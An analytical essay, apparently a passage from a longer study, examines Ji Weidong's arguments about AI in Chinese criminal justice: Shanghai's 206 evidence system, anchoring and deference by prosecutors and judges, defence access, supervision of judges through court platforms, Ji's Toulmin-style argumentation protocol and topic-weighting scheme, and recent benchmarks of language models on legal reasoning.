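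Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (2017) describes the software's aim as helping to detect holes and contradictions. A Shanghai police officer went further in a 2019 report that the Oxford Institute cites, saying that the software made it impossible for the police to fabricate or omit evidence. That can't be right, because a false confession that fits the scene has no holes or contradictions. If the officer in the theft case feeds the lodger the right details before the second interview, the confessions will agree and the warning will never appear. Honest witnesses, however, often contradict themselves. The software is much more useful against carelessness than against an officer who knows what it checks.

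### Do officials defer to it?

Ji does not appear to have commented directly on the 206 System. The body of his 2018 article discusses other Shanghai systems but never names this one, although the 206 System's trial run was under way when the Party commission's experts toured the city in June 2017. What follows applies his general arguments to it.

The best evidence comes from *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin 2025), which draws on data from Shanghai's prosecutors and on fieldwork. Lin teaches at Ji's university, and Wu took his doctorate there. The paper examines three settings in which prosecutors and judges use the system, and its summary describes the system's use in detention decisions, sentencing recommendations and plea negotiations. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the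 system's help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

The differences are substantial, but it is unclear how much of them the software caused. If prosecutors tend to use it in simple cases, those cases would have gone faster and met less resistance anyway. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality, because a model trained on past sentences will match judges' habits, good or bad. And a judge who consults the same system may see much the same suggestion as the prosecutor, in which case some of their agreement comes from using the same software.

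The fieldwork bears more directly on Ji's prediction that officials will come to rely on software. Wu and Lin describe an anchoring effect, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later judgment towards it. Prosecutors who began with the suggested sentence found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. Ji worried about judges, but a judge normally receives the prosecutor's recommendation, so the program's suggestion can influence the court even if the judge never opens the program.

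They also found that when a sentence is wrong, the system lets the prosecutor or judge blame the algorithm or its developer. Ji expected something close to this from the dual structure of judge and data company. The fieldwork supports his prediction well on both points, although it shows how the effects arise rather than how large or common they are.

Some evidence suggests that officials may not defer to the system. Wu and Lin's study lists utilisation among its problems, and officials can't defer to a system they don't use. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, find that Chinese courts and prosecutors use AI mainly for routine work such as transferring files and generating documents. They class Shanghai's system as decision support, because it offers a sentence for reference and the judge decides. In Suzhou's courts, however,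 software writes the judgment in simple cases and the judge only has to confirm it, which Guo and Yang think partly undermines the judge's autonomy. They found no system in China that decides cases by itself.

Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This would take little extra work and would reduce anchoring. If judges also had to record that opinion, researchers could compare it with the final sentence and measure how much the software changes their decisions.

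### What the defence can see

The evidence supports Ji most clearly here. Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 System and cannot challenge its algorithms, and according to Wu and Lin they often don't know that prosecutors are using it. Companies keep its workings secret by claiming them as trade secrets. The courtroom screens of January 2019 do not change this, because they show the defence the evidence but not the system's assessment of it.

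The harm is greatest in plea negotiations. The lodger has to decide whether three years is a good offer, and only the prosecution has an estimate. His lawyer can search for similar cases with a commercial tool such as Fa Xiaotao, but cannot find out which cases or assumptions about the lodger the prosecutor's system used. Guo and Yang point out that negotiating a sentence requires the defence to have some bargaining power, and that AI weakens whatever power it has.

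A similar problem arises earlier in a case, when officials decide whether to detain a suspect. Chinese law allows arrest when bail would not prevent dangers such as flight, a new crime or interference with witnesses. Several places now use tools that score this risk. The Shanghai High Court's tool has 32 indicators, one in Guangzhou's Nansha district has 43, and one in Yuncheng, in Shanxi province, has 60. The law is the same in all three places, so the choice of indicators reflects local decisions about what counts as dangerous. Suspects cannot challenge the indicators unless they can see them. Guo and Yang also know of no data that clearly show the scores are better than officials' own judgment.

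They would give the accused five rights: to know when the authorities use AI, to have a say in whether they use it, to access the data and algorithms, to receive an explanation, and to get expert help. This fills much of the gap in Ji's own proposals. Liu Zifan (2022), in *Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, has a simpler proposal, to let defence lawyers use the 206 System themselves. That might help the lodger more than a right to the source code, because his lawyer could enter the case again with the jewellery returned or the victim's forgiveness added, and see how many months each would take off the sentence.

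### One evidence standard for three institutions

The 206 System's checklists in one sense preserve the free evaluation of evidence, because a checklist that requires a valuation does not tell the judge how much to believe the witness who supplied it. The system may even help the defence by showing where a case file lacks evidence. Cui says it pushes the police to collect evidence properly from the start, so that an early mistake does not affect the whole case.

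Officials may mistake a complete file for a proven case. Suppose the lodger's file passes every check, but the judge finds the confession oddly rehearsed. Under free evaluation, that doubt may be a good reason to acquit. But the judge must now explain it even though the software has passed the file and the police and prosecutors prepared it to the same standard. Fan Chuanming (2024), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Constant View"), warns that evidence guides and databases of evidence standards may depart from free evaluation, and cites Cui's own book as a local example.

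Liu Zifan adds that shared standards weaken the checks between institutions. Prosecutors are supposed to examine the work of the police, and judges the work of both. If all three use the same software, they will tend to reach the same conclusion, and the procedure will resemble a production line, much as Ji complained after the 2017 inspection. For example, suppose an officer, a prosecutor and a judge would each miss one forged receipt in five. If they checked independently, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three, but if they all simply trusted a program with the same error rate, one in five would.

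Real officials are not independent of each other, and few would trust a program completely, so the true difference is smaller. Liu also acknowledges that Chinese police, prosecutors and courts already cooperated well but checked each other poorly. The system makes this weakness harder to repair, although it was meant to put the trial at the centre. Liu would limit automated evidence review to simple cases. That seems too restrictive, because an automated search for contradictions is most useful in a complex file. It would be better to let the software flag problems in any case but never certify that a file is sound.

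### Who controls the judge

Ji worries most that judges will lose power to algorithms and the companies that build them. Fan and Luo think the judges' own superiors benefit most.

In Fan's account, court presidents and division heads used to supervise judges by approving certain decisions beforehand and reviewing finished cases afterwards. Now that judges do all their work on a shared platform, supervisors can check it at any moment. One warning system in the Shanghai courts compares a judge's handling of a case with a set standard at 23 points. Judges are always visible to supervisors they cannot see, which Fan compares to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. The philosopher Michel Foucault made the Panopticon a symbol of modern power.

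This arrangement has force because Chinese judges' promotion, bonuses and discipline depend on their appraisal scores, so the safest course is to use less discretion and stay close to the standard. Fan distinguishes the resulting uniformity from real consistency, in which a judge treats cases alike because the same principle governs them, and sometimes departs from earlier decisions for that reason. He accepts that supervision has benefits. He argues mainly from policy documents and theory, and does not measure how judges respond.

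Luo, who did fieldwork, reports that judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and that court authorities, not the law, often define what counts as similar. If a draft departs from earlier rulings, the system raises an alert, and the judge must justify the departure to the court's leaders before going on. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges in one Jiangsu court called the drafting platform "multiple-choice justice". Luo sees a political purpose in this, because the Party has long regarded judicial discretion as a risk.

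The origins of the 206 System fit this diagnosis better than Ji's. A Party commission ordered the system, a court president ran the project, and officials advised iFlytek's staff on the legal standards to put into the code. The company may have shaped the result in ways the officials did not notice, but it was carrying out a public policy. Ji's example of "data cages" suggests that he also saw the managerial side, though he emphasized it less.

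The anchoring that Wu and Lin describe, however, does not depend on supervision, because a number on a screen can influence a prosecutor who works alone. A court could test the two diagnoses by sending deviation alerts only to the judge in some divisions and to both the judge and the leadership in others. Fan and Luo would have identified the stronger cause if judges departed from the suggestion much more often when nobody else saw the alert, and Ji would have if judges followed it just as closely.

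The remedies also differ. Ji wanted a law defining contractors' duties, but that would do little to protect a judge whose court president receives the alerts. That judge needs limits on who may see the alerts and on their use in appraisals.

### Shanghai's digital court

Jia Yu, a later president of the Shanghai High Court, defends this kind of supervision. In *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"), Jia (2024) argues that courts cannot maintain quality by hand. Cases rose from about 13 million in 2012 to more than 33 million in 2022 while the number of judges hardly changed, and judges in basic-level courts closed an average of 274 cases each in 2022. Appeals and spot checks catch only some of the errors. Jia also acknowledges that engineers built earlier systems without understanding judges' work, and that judges hardly used some of the most expensive ones.

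His digital court works differently from the 206 System and covers civil cases and enforcement as well as crime. A judge notices a recurring mistake and writes a rule for finding it. A team turns the rule into a model, tests it on old cases, and may then embed it in the software that judges use. By June 2024 the city's courts had proposed more than 6,000 uses for such models, built 1,390 models and embedded more than 320. Judges report whether a model's warnings help, and a model whose warnings rarely help must be improved or withdrawn.

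Many of these models are hard to object to. One finds debtors who have paid in full but are still under spending restrictions. Another found 923 suspected sham claims meant to extract money from the sale of Shanghai car number plates. Ji's arguments about discretion have little force here, because the restrictions on a debtor who has paid should be lifted and the judge has no choice to make.

Other models affect decisions left to judges' discretion. Shanghai's courts found that the clients of certain legal representatives received suspended sentences far more often than normal. The system now puts such representatives on a watch list and alerts court leaders, who must review their cases closely. This may well uncover bribery. But the clients of a lawyer who is simply good at arguing for suspended sentences will also receive them more often, and the judge in that lawyer's next case will know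 that court leaders are watching.

Jia insists, in line with the SPC's 2022 opinion, that the judge remains the decision-maker and that algorithms will supply only a reference answer. Yet he also cites Fan's observation that judges now work under the platform's constant "gaze". Fan saw this as a threat, while Jia treats it as part of the reform's design. Jia also proposes that courts consider disciplining judges who ignore a warning, seriously break the law or procedure, and cause a major error as a result. The category is narrow, but the prospect of discipline gives judges a reason to follow doubtful warnings as well as sound ones.

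## A proposal to model legal argument by computer

Ji has also described legal software he would welcome. In his 2019 article in *法学研究* (*Chinese Journal of Law*), he asks how a computer could support legal argument instead of displacing it. He offers a method and a small worked example, but no working system.

### Interpretation and argumentation

The plan depends on a distinction between legal interpretation and legal argumentation. Interpretation (法律解释) means working out what a rule says and applying it to the facts, which nineteenth-century jurists treated as a syllogism. If the syllogism yields a single answer, the judgment is as legitimate as the statute behind it. Ji calls this a "complete world". Programmers can write down every step, as British researchers did for nationality law in 1986.

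The rule and the facts often allow several answers, in which case the statute alone cannot justify the judge's choice. Ji thinks the justification has to come from argumentation (法律议论), the open exchange of claims, reasons and rebuttals under a fair procedure. He borrows the Japanese legal philosopher Inoue Tatsuo's description of argumentation, in which people justify only the claims in dispute, and only to those who dispute them. Objectors must give reasons, and either side may appeal to beliefs that both hold. A judgment is justified once no objections remain.

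Ji has in mind the agreement of a "universal audience", so the test depends on what reasonable people would accept, and a judge still has to decide that. Almost no contested judgment would pass the test if it were taken literally, because the loser usually still objects.

In Ji's view, court software had dealt almost entirely with interpretation. Even HYPO, an American system that reasons from precedents, compares cases along dimensions its designers chose, but parties in court can raise a consideration that nobody listed.

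Ji names two obstacles to going further. One is the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing what is relevant. A person who hears a loan dispute knows without thinking that the colour of the ink doesn't matter, but might if the borrower says the lender altered the contract. A program without common sense has to consider every possibility or rely on someone's list of what is relevant. The other is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A program can link "threat" to "coercion", and "coercion" to an invalid contract, but nothing connects these symbols to real threats. Ji concluded in 2019 that AI could handle single reasoning tasks in limited fields, but not arguments full of change, emotion and creativity.

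### A format for claim and reply

Ji proposes a common format, which he calls a communication protocol, so that computers can handle argumentation. It follows the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into parts by function. Ji lists a claim, the relevant facts, grounds, proof and rebuttal, plus a variable for the strength of the argument. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) calls Toulmin's scheme intuitive for lawyers and jurors. It adds that the warrant, the general rule that connects the facts to the claim, is usually left implicit.

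Suppose that in the loan dispute the drafting software got wrong, the lender claims 90,000 yuan, and the supporting fact is a signed contract for that sum. The warrant is that people owe what they sign for, and contract law backs it. The borrower's rebuttal is that 30,000 yuan of the sum is unpaid interest the lender added to the principal. If the software had to lay out its judgment in this format, the judge would see at once that it had not answered the rebuttal, which is much easier to miss in fluent prose.

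A whole case is a chain of such steps. Ji's proposal, which cites Thomas Gordon's computer model of pleading, lets a party make a claim, concede, deny, cite a rule, offer an argument or a rebuttal, or withdraw. The parties can also argue over whether a rule is valid and which of two rules takes priority. Rules on speaking turns and the burden of proof stop the exchange from using up the court's time.

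This part of the plan is still useful. *GroundWork* (2026) uses Toulmin's scheme to let people and language models work on the same argument. In its example, a city debates protected bike lanes. Someone may accept the evidence but question the warrant, or add an exception for streets where losing a traffic lane would block emergency vehicles. Ji wanted the format so that programs could follow an argument. A language model can read the pleadings as written, so the format is now more useful to the people who check the model.

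### Topics and meta-rules

The protocol gives an argument only its form. Ji takes the content from topics, which in legal theory are standard points that lawyers on either side can argue from. In 1971 the German jurist Gerhard Struck listed 64 of them. Some concern procedure, such as hearing the other side and not judging one's own case. Others concern substance, such as the rule that an owner bears accidental loss. A few help when there are no further reasons to decide by, such as dividing a thing equally when in doubt, or drawing lots if it can't be divided.

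Ji thinks the 64 topics basically elaborate the American philosopher Lon Fuller's eight standards for good law. Fuller wanted laws to be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and he wanted governments to follow them. The fit seems loose, because Ji matches only 26 of the topics to a standard in a footnote, though he gives these as examples, and it is hard to see which standard would require owners to bear accidental loss. He concedes that the list is untidy and a subjective hypothesis.

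The catalogue, like the Wuhan expert system, is an example of what *法律人工智能新范式* ("A New Paradigm for Legal AI") classes as the symbolic approach. A hand-written list has the advantage that lawyers can read it and object to it.

Topics often conflict, and the list doesn't rank them, so Ji also needs meta-rules. His example is estoppel (禁止反言), which stops people from contradicting an earlier statement on which someone else has relied. Drawing on the Japanese scholar Nakano Teiichirō, he gives five meta-rules for it:

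- Apply estoppel if allowing the contradiction would cost the person who relied on the statement more than forbidding it would cost the person who made it.
- Apply it less strictly if the right in dispute has to follow actual circumstances more than the balance between the parties.
- Lean towards applying it if the person who relied on the statement would otherwise have no legal remedy.
- Lean further that way the longer the earlier conduct lasted.
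- Protect reliance even at serious cost to the person who made the statement, if that person had an improper purpose or was grossly at fault.

Suppose a landlord tells a shopkeeper for three years that paying the rent a week late is fine, then ends the lease over a late payment because a chain store has offered more. Eviction would cost the shopkeeper 200,000 yuan, while keeping the lease would cost the landlord 300,000, so the comparison of losses favours the landlord. The three years of assurances favour the shopkeeper, and so does the landlord's motive if wanting a higher rent counts as an improper purpose. A program could apply the list only after someone had decided whether it counts. The list is still a great improvement on the fixed month values at Zichuan, because the parties can see each item and argue about it.

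### Turning values into numbers

Ji wants to go further and calculate value judgments. From 2006 the Japanese scholar Hirata, with help from mathematicians, tried to express legal value judgments as a function of two variables, the jurist and the legal environment. In civil cases the function has four operators: fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. Each produces a score by its own standard, and a final step combines the scores. Ji adds weights and suggests that an AI system should maximise the result, so that value judgments settle arguments that could continue forever if people relied on logic alone.

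Suppose the judge in the loan dispute can either order an accountant's report or rule on the contract alone. On a ten-point scale, the report scores 9 for fairness and 3 for speed, and the immediate ruling scores 5 and 9. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 for fairness and 0.3 for speed, the report scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.2. With equal weights, the immediate ruling does, by 7 to 6, so the result depends on the choice of weights. A weighted sum also lets enough speed make up for any amount of unfairness, which no legal system that guarantees a hearing should accept.

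Ji suggests several sources for the weights, including the structured comparisons of the operations researcher Thomas Saaty, Google's PageRank, and how often legal arguments, judgments, the press and online opinion mention a principle. He works through one other method, which derives the weights from a network of topics.

The example has six topics, here called A to F. Lines join topics that are related in argument: A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. The simplest measure of a topic's importance is its number of lines, which puts C first with four.

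A link to an important topic should arguably count for more than a link to a marginal one. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich's method therefore replaces each topic's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. C's neighbours are A, B, D and E, so its new score is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. D's neighbours are C, E and F, so its new score is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The method repeats this step until the proportions between the scores settle, then divides every score by the largest.

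| Topic | Links | Score after one round | Ji's final score | Recomputed final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Ji's table mistakenly ranks D and E first and C third. Once the proportions have settled, the scores of each topic's neighbours add up to the same multiple, λ, of its own score. If C, D and E each score 1, then A and B, whose only neighbour is C, each score 1/λ, and F, whose neighbours are D and E, scores 2/λ. The scores of C's neighbours then add up to 2 + 2/λ, and so do those of D's and E's. Setting that sum equal to λ gives λ = 1 + √3, or about 2.73, so the three topics tie exactly.

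The figure of 0.89 is C's score after a single round (8/9), whereas the other scores in Ji's row are final. As the rounds continue, C alternates between scoring below and above D (8 against 9, then 26 against 23, then 62 against 67). The relative gap widens slightly at first and then shrinks towards zero.

The correction removes the main contrast between the two methods. Under Bonacich's method, C stays in first place instead of dropping to third, as Ji has it. D and E tie with C because their better-connected neighbours make up for their having fewer links. Ji is right that the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrows, from 0.75 to 0.63. He takes this as a sign that the method reflects the network's structure better, but a narrower gap doesn't bring the scores closer to the weight that the topics should have in law.

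### Prominence and legal weight

Ji's precedent for this approach is *Network Analysis and the Law*, in which Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007) mapped the citations among 26,681 majority opinions that the US Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005. They decided against Bonacich's measure because it is biased against recent law. Opinions that nobody has cited score zero and add nothing to the scores of the cases they cite. Their own method gives each case a score for inward relevance, which is high if well-grounded opinions cite it, and one for outward relevance, which is high if it cites influential opinions.

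These scores help predict which cases the Court will cite. A rise of one standard deviation in inward relevance increased the chance that the Court would cite a case in a given year by 51.4%, compared with 32.3% for a similar rise in the plain citation count. Press attention was a much poorer guide, which weakens the case for Ji's idea of counting media mentions. Front-page coverage in the *New York Times* increased the chance by 30.2%, while the maximum inward relevance increased it by 249.1%.

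Predicting which cases a court will cite is different from deciding which principle should prevail. Fowler and colleagues measured relevance, not authority, so an opinion that limits an earlier case counts as much as one that follows it. Hitt (2016), in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, likewise finds that Supreme Court citations capture general relevance well but are less suitable for measuring legal authority. The rankings also change with the kinds of cases the Court hears. In 1955, 19 of the 20 most inwardly relevant cases concerned the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. By 2005, most of the top cases concerned the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion.

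The rule that nobody may judge their own case, which appears in Struck's catalogue, is a good counterexample to weighting by citations. Almost everyone accepts the rule, so courts seldom need to discuss it. A citation network might therefore give it little weight, even though a judgment that breaks it should not stand.

Fowler and colleagues also treat only the order of their scores as meaningful, because the distances between them are arbitrary. Ji wants to multiply by such scores, but F's score of 0.73 cannot serve as a coefficient if it means only that F ranks below D.

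Media and online mentions are an even worse basis for the weights, for a reason Ji himself gives earlier in the article. Drawing on the American judge Stephen Breyer, he warns that people overreact to dramatic dangers and neglect more likely ones, and he wants calmer, less political discussion among experts. Counting mentions would build the same distortion into the weights, and in China censorship would distort them further.

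Better data would not solve this problem. Chen Hung-Ju (2020), in *初探目的解釋在法律人工智慧系統之運用可能* ("A First Look at Purposive Interpretation in Legal AI Systems"), argues that a computer model may be able to reason towards a given purpose, but that this does not explain why the purpose should bind anyone. Counting cases to produce a weight likewise does not explain why the weight should bind anyone. A judge could still use the counts as a reminder of principles that usually arise together, which would be more modest and safer.

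### What language models can do

Ji's account of the limits of AI predates ChatGPT, and not everyone accepted it even then. Chiou Wen-Tsong (2020), in *第二波人工智慧知識學習與生產對法學的挑戰* ("The Challenge of Second-Wave AI to Legal Scholarship"), argued that machine learning could absorb tacit knowledge if its examples were broad enough, and could imitate legal argument and discretion. Chiou saw a danger that it would also absorb people's bad habits and errors.

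Recent evidence from Chinese law favours Chiou. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the facts of 3,462 real cases and had them write the reasoning and the ruling. A score of 1 means full agreement with the real judgment. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.80 in criminal cases, 0.73 in civil cases and 0.68 in administrative ones. Depending on the type of case, the top scores were between 0.81 and 0.83 for identifying the disputed issues, but only between 0.58 and 0.75 for citing the right statutes.

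Ji expected nearly the reverse, that software would find the rules easily and struggle with what the parties were really arguing about. *CLaw* (2025), which covers all 306 national statutes, also found that most models had great difficulty reproducing legal provisions faithfully. A court can reduce this weakness by connecting the model to a statute database, as older systems did.

However, the *ChJGBench* test leaves out much of what Ji means by argumentation. The models received the facts as the court had found them, and judges usually know the outcome by the time they write up the facts. No opposing party responded to the models' arguments. A model also lost marks whenever it disagreed with the court, even if the court was wrong.

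In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing argument. They used American legal concepts from CATO, a successor to HYPO, and asked models which differences between a new case and a precedent could justify a different result. The models were good at listing differences. They scored between 65% and 92% at judging whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay a given difference, but only between 11% and 34% when they had to find every significant difference. The marking was strict, since one missing item made an answer wrong. Newer models have replaced those tested, which included GPT-5, so the low scores may no longer hold.

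A conventional program had worked out the correct answers from formal rules. This suggests that a language model could read the file while a rule-based program checks the structure of the argument, a division of labour that would suit Ji's plan.

Ji's doubts about values have more support. *LexGenius* (2025) compared 12 models with human experts and found that the models were particularly weak at trading values against each other and tended to avoid difficult judgments. This result is also a year old. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) points out that most existing tests emphasise recall and correct answers over complex reasoning.

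*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a question closer to Ji's concern, namely which features of an advocate's case persuade a model acting as judge. It looks at the number of arguments, and at whether the first, last and main ones rely on text, purpose, precedent or the legal system as a whole. A model that decided only by which side made more arguments would fail Ji's standard, no matter how often it agreed with real courts.

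### Oversight and the limits of computation

Ji thought that deep learning from images, behaviour and language might one day bring a leap in quality. Even then, he wanted legal experts to intervene in the learning process and monitor it. Deep learning finds its own features in the data, whereas people chose them in older machine learning, and this makes the results harder to predict, explain and control. To prevent algorithmic dictatorship, he also wanted court systems to leave enough room for argument. His later article *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* (2025) describes large models as free of programmed feature design and calls for both legal and technical due process.

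The demand for oversight is reasonable but vague. Ji doesn't say who would choose the experts, whether they could stop a court from using a system, or what they would examine. His protocol could help with the last question, because an expert can check a stated warrant far more easily than the inside of a neural network.

He also argues from logic for keeping debate open. A teacher of rhetoric takes half of a student's fee at once and is to receive the rest when the student wins a first case. The teacher then sues for the rest. If the student wins, the court rules that no payment is due, but the contract now requires it. Ji compares such loops to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The comparison does little to distinguish judges from machines, because judges have no such procedure either. A judge could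 dismiss the claim as premature and let the teacher sue again, and a program could propose the same ruling.

Ji's 2026 essay, which began as remarks at a Hong Kong forum in October 2025, sets Descartes against Leibniz on the limits of computation. He put Michael Polanyi, the theorist of tacit knowledge, on Descartes's side, and the computer scientist Herbert Simon, who predicted that machines would do whatever people can do, on Leibniz's. He did not apply the dispute to courts. In 2019, however, he had praised Leibniz's mathematical art of combining topics, so his plan takes its method from Leibniz's side and its limits from Descartes's. The method and the limits are compatible if the parties can dispute the weights and the judge can reject the result, but not if the court must adopt whichever outcome has the highest total.
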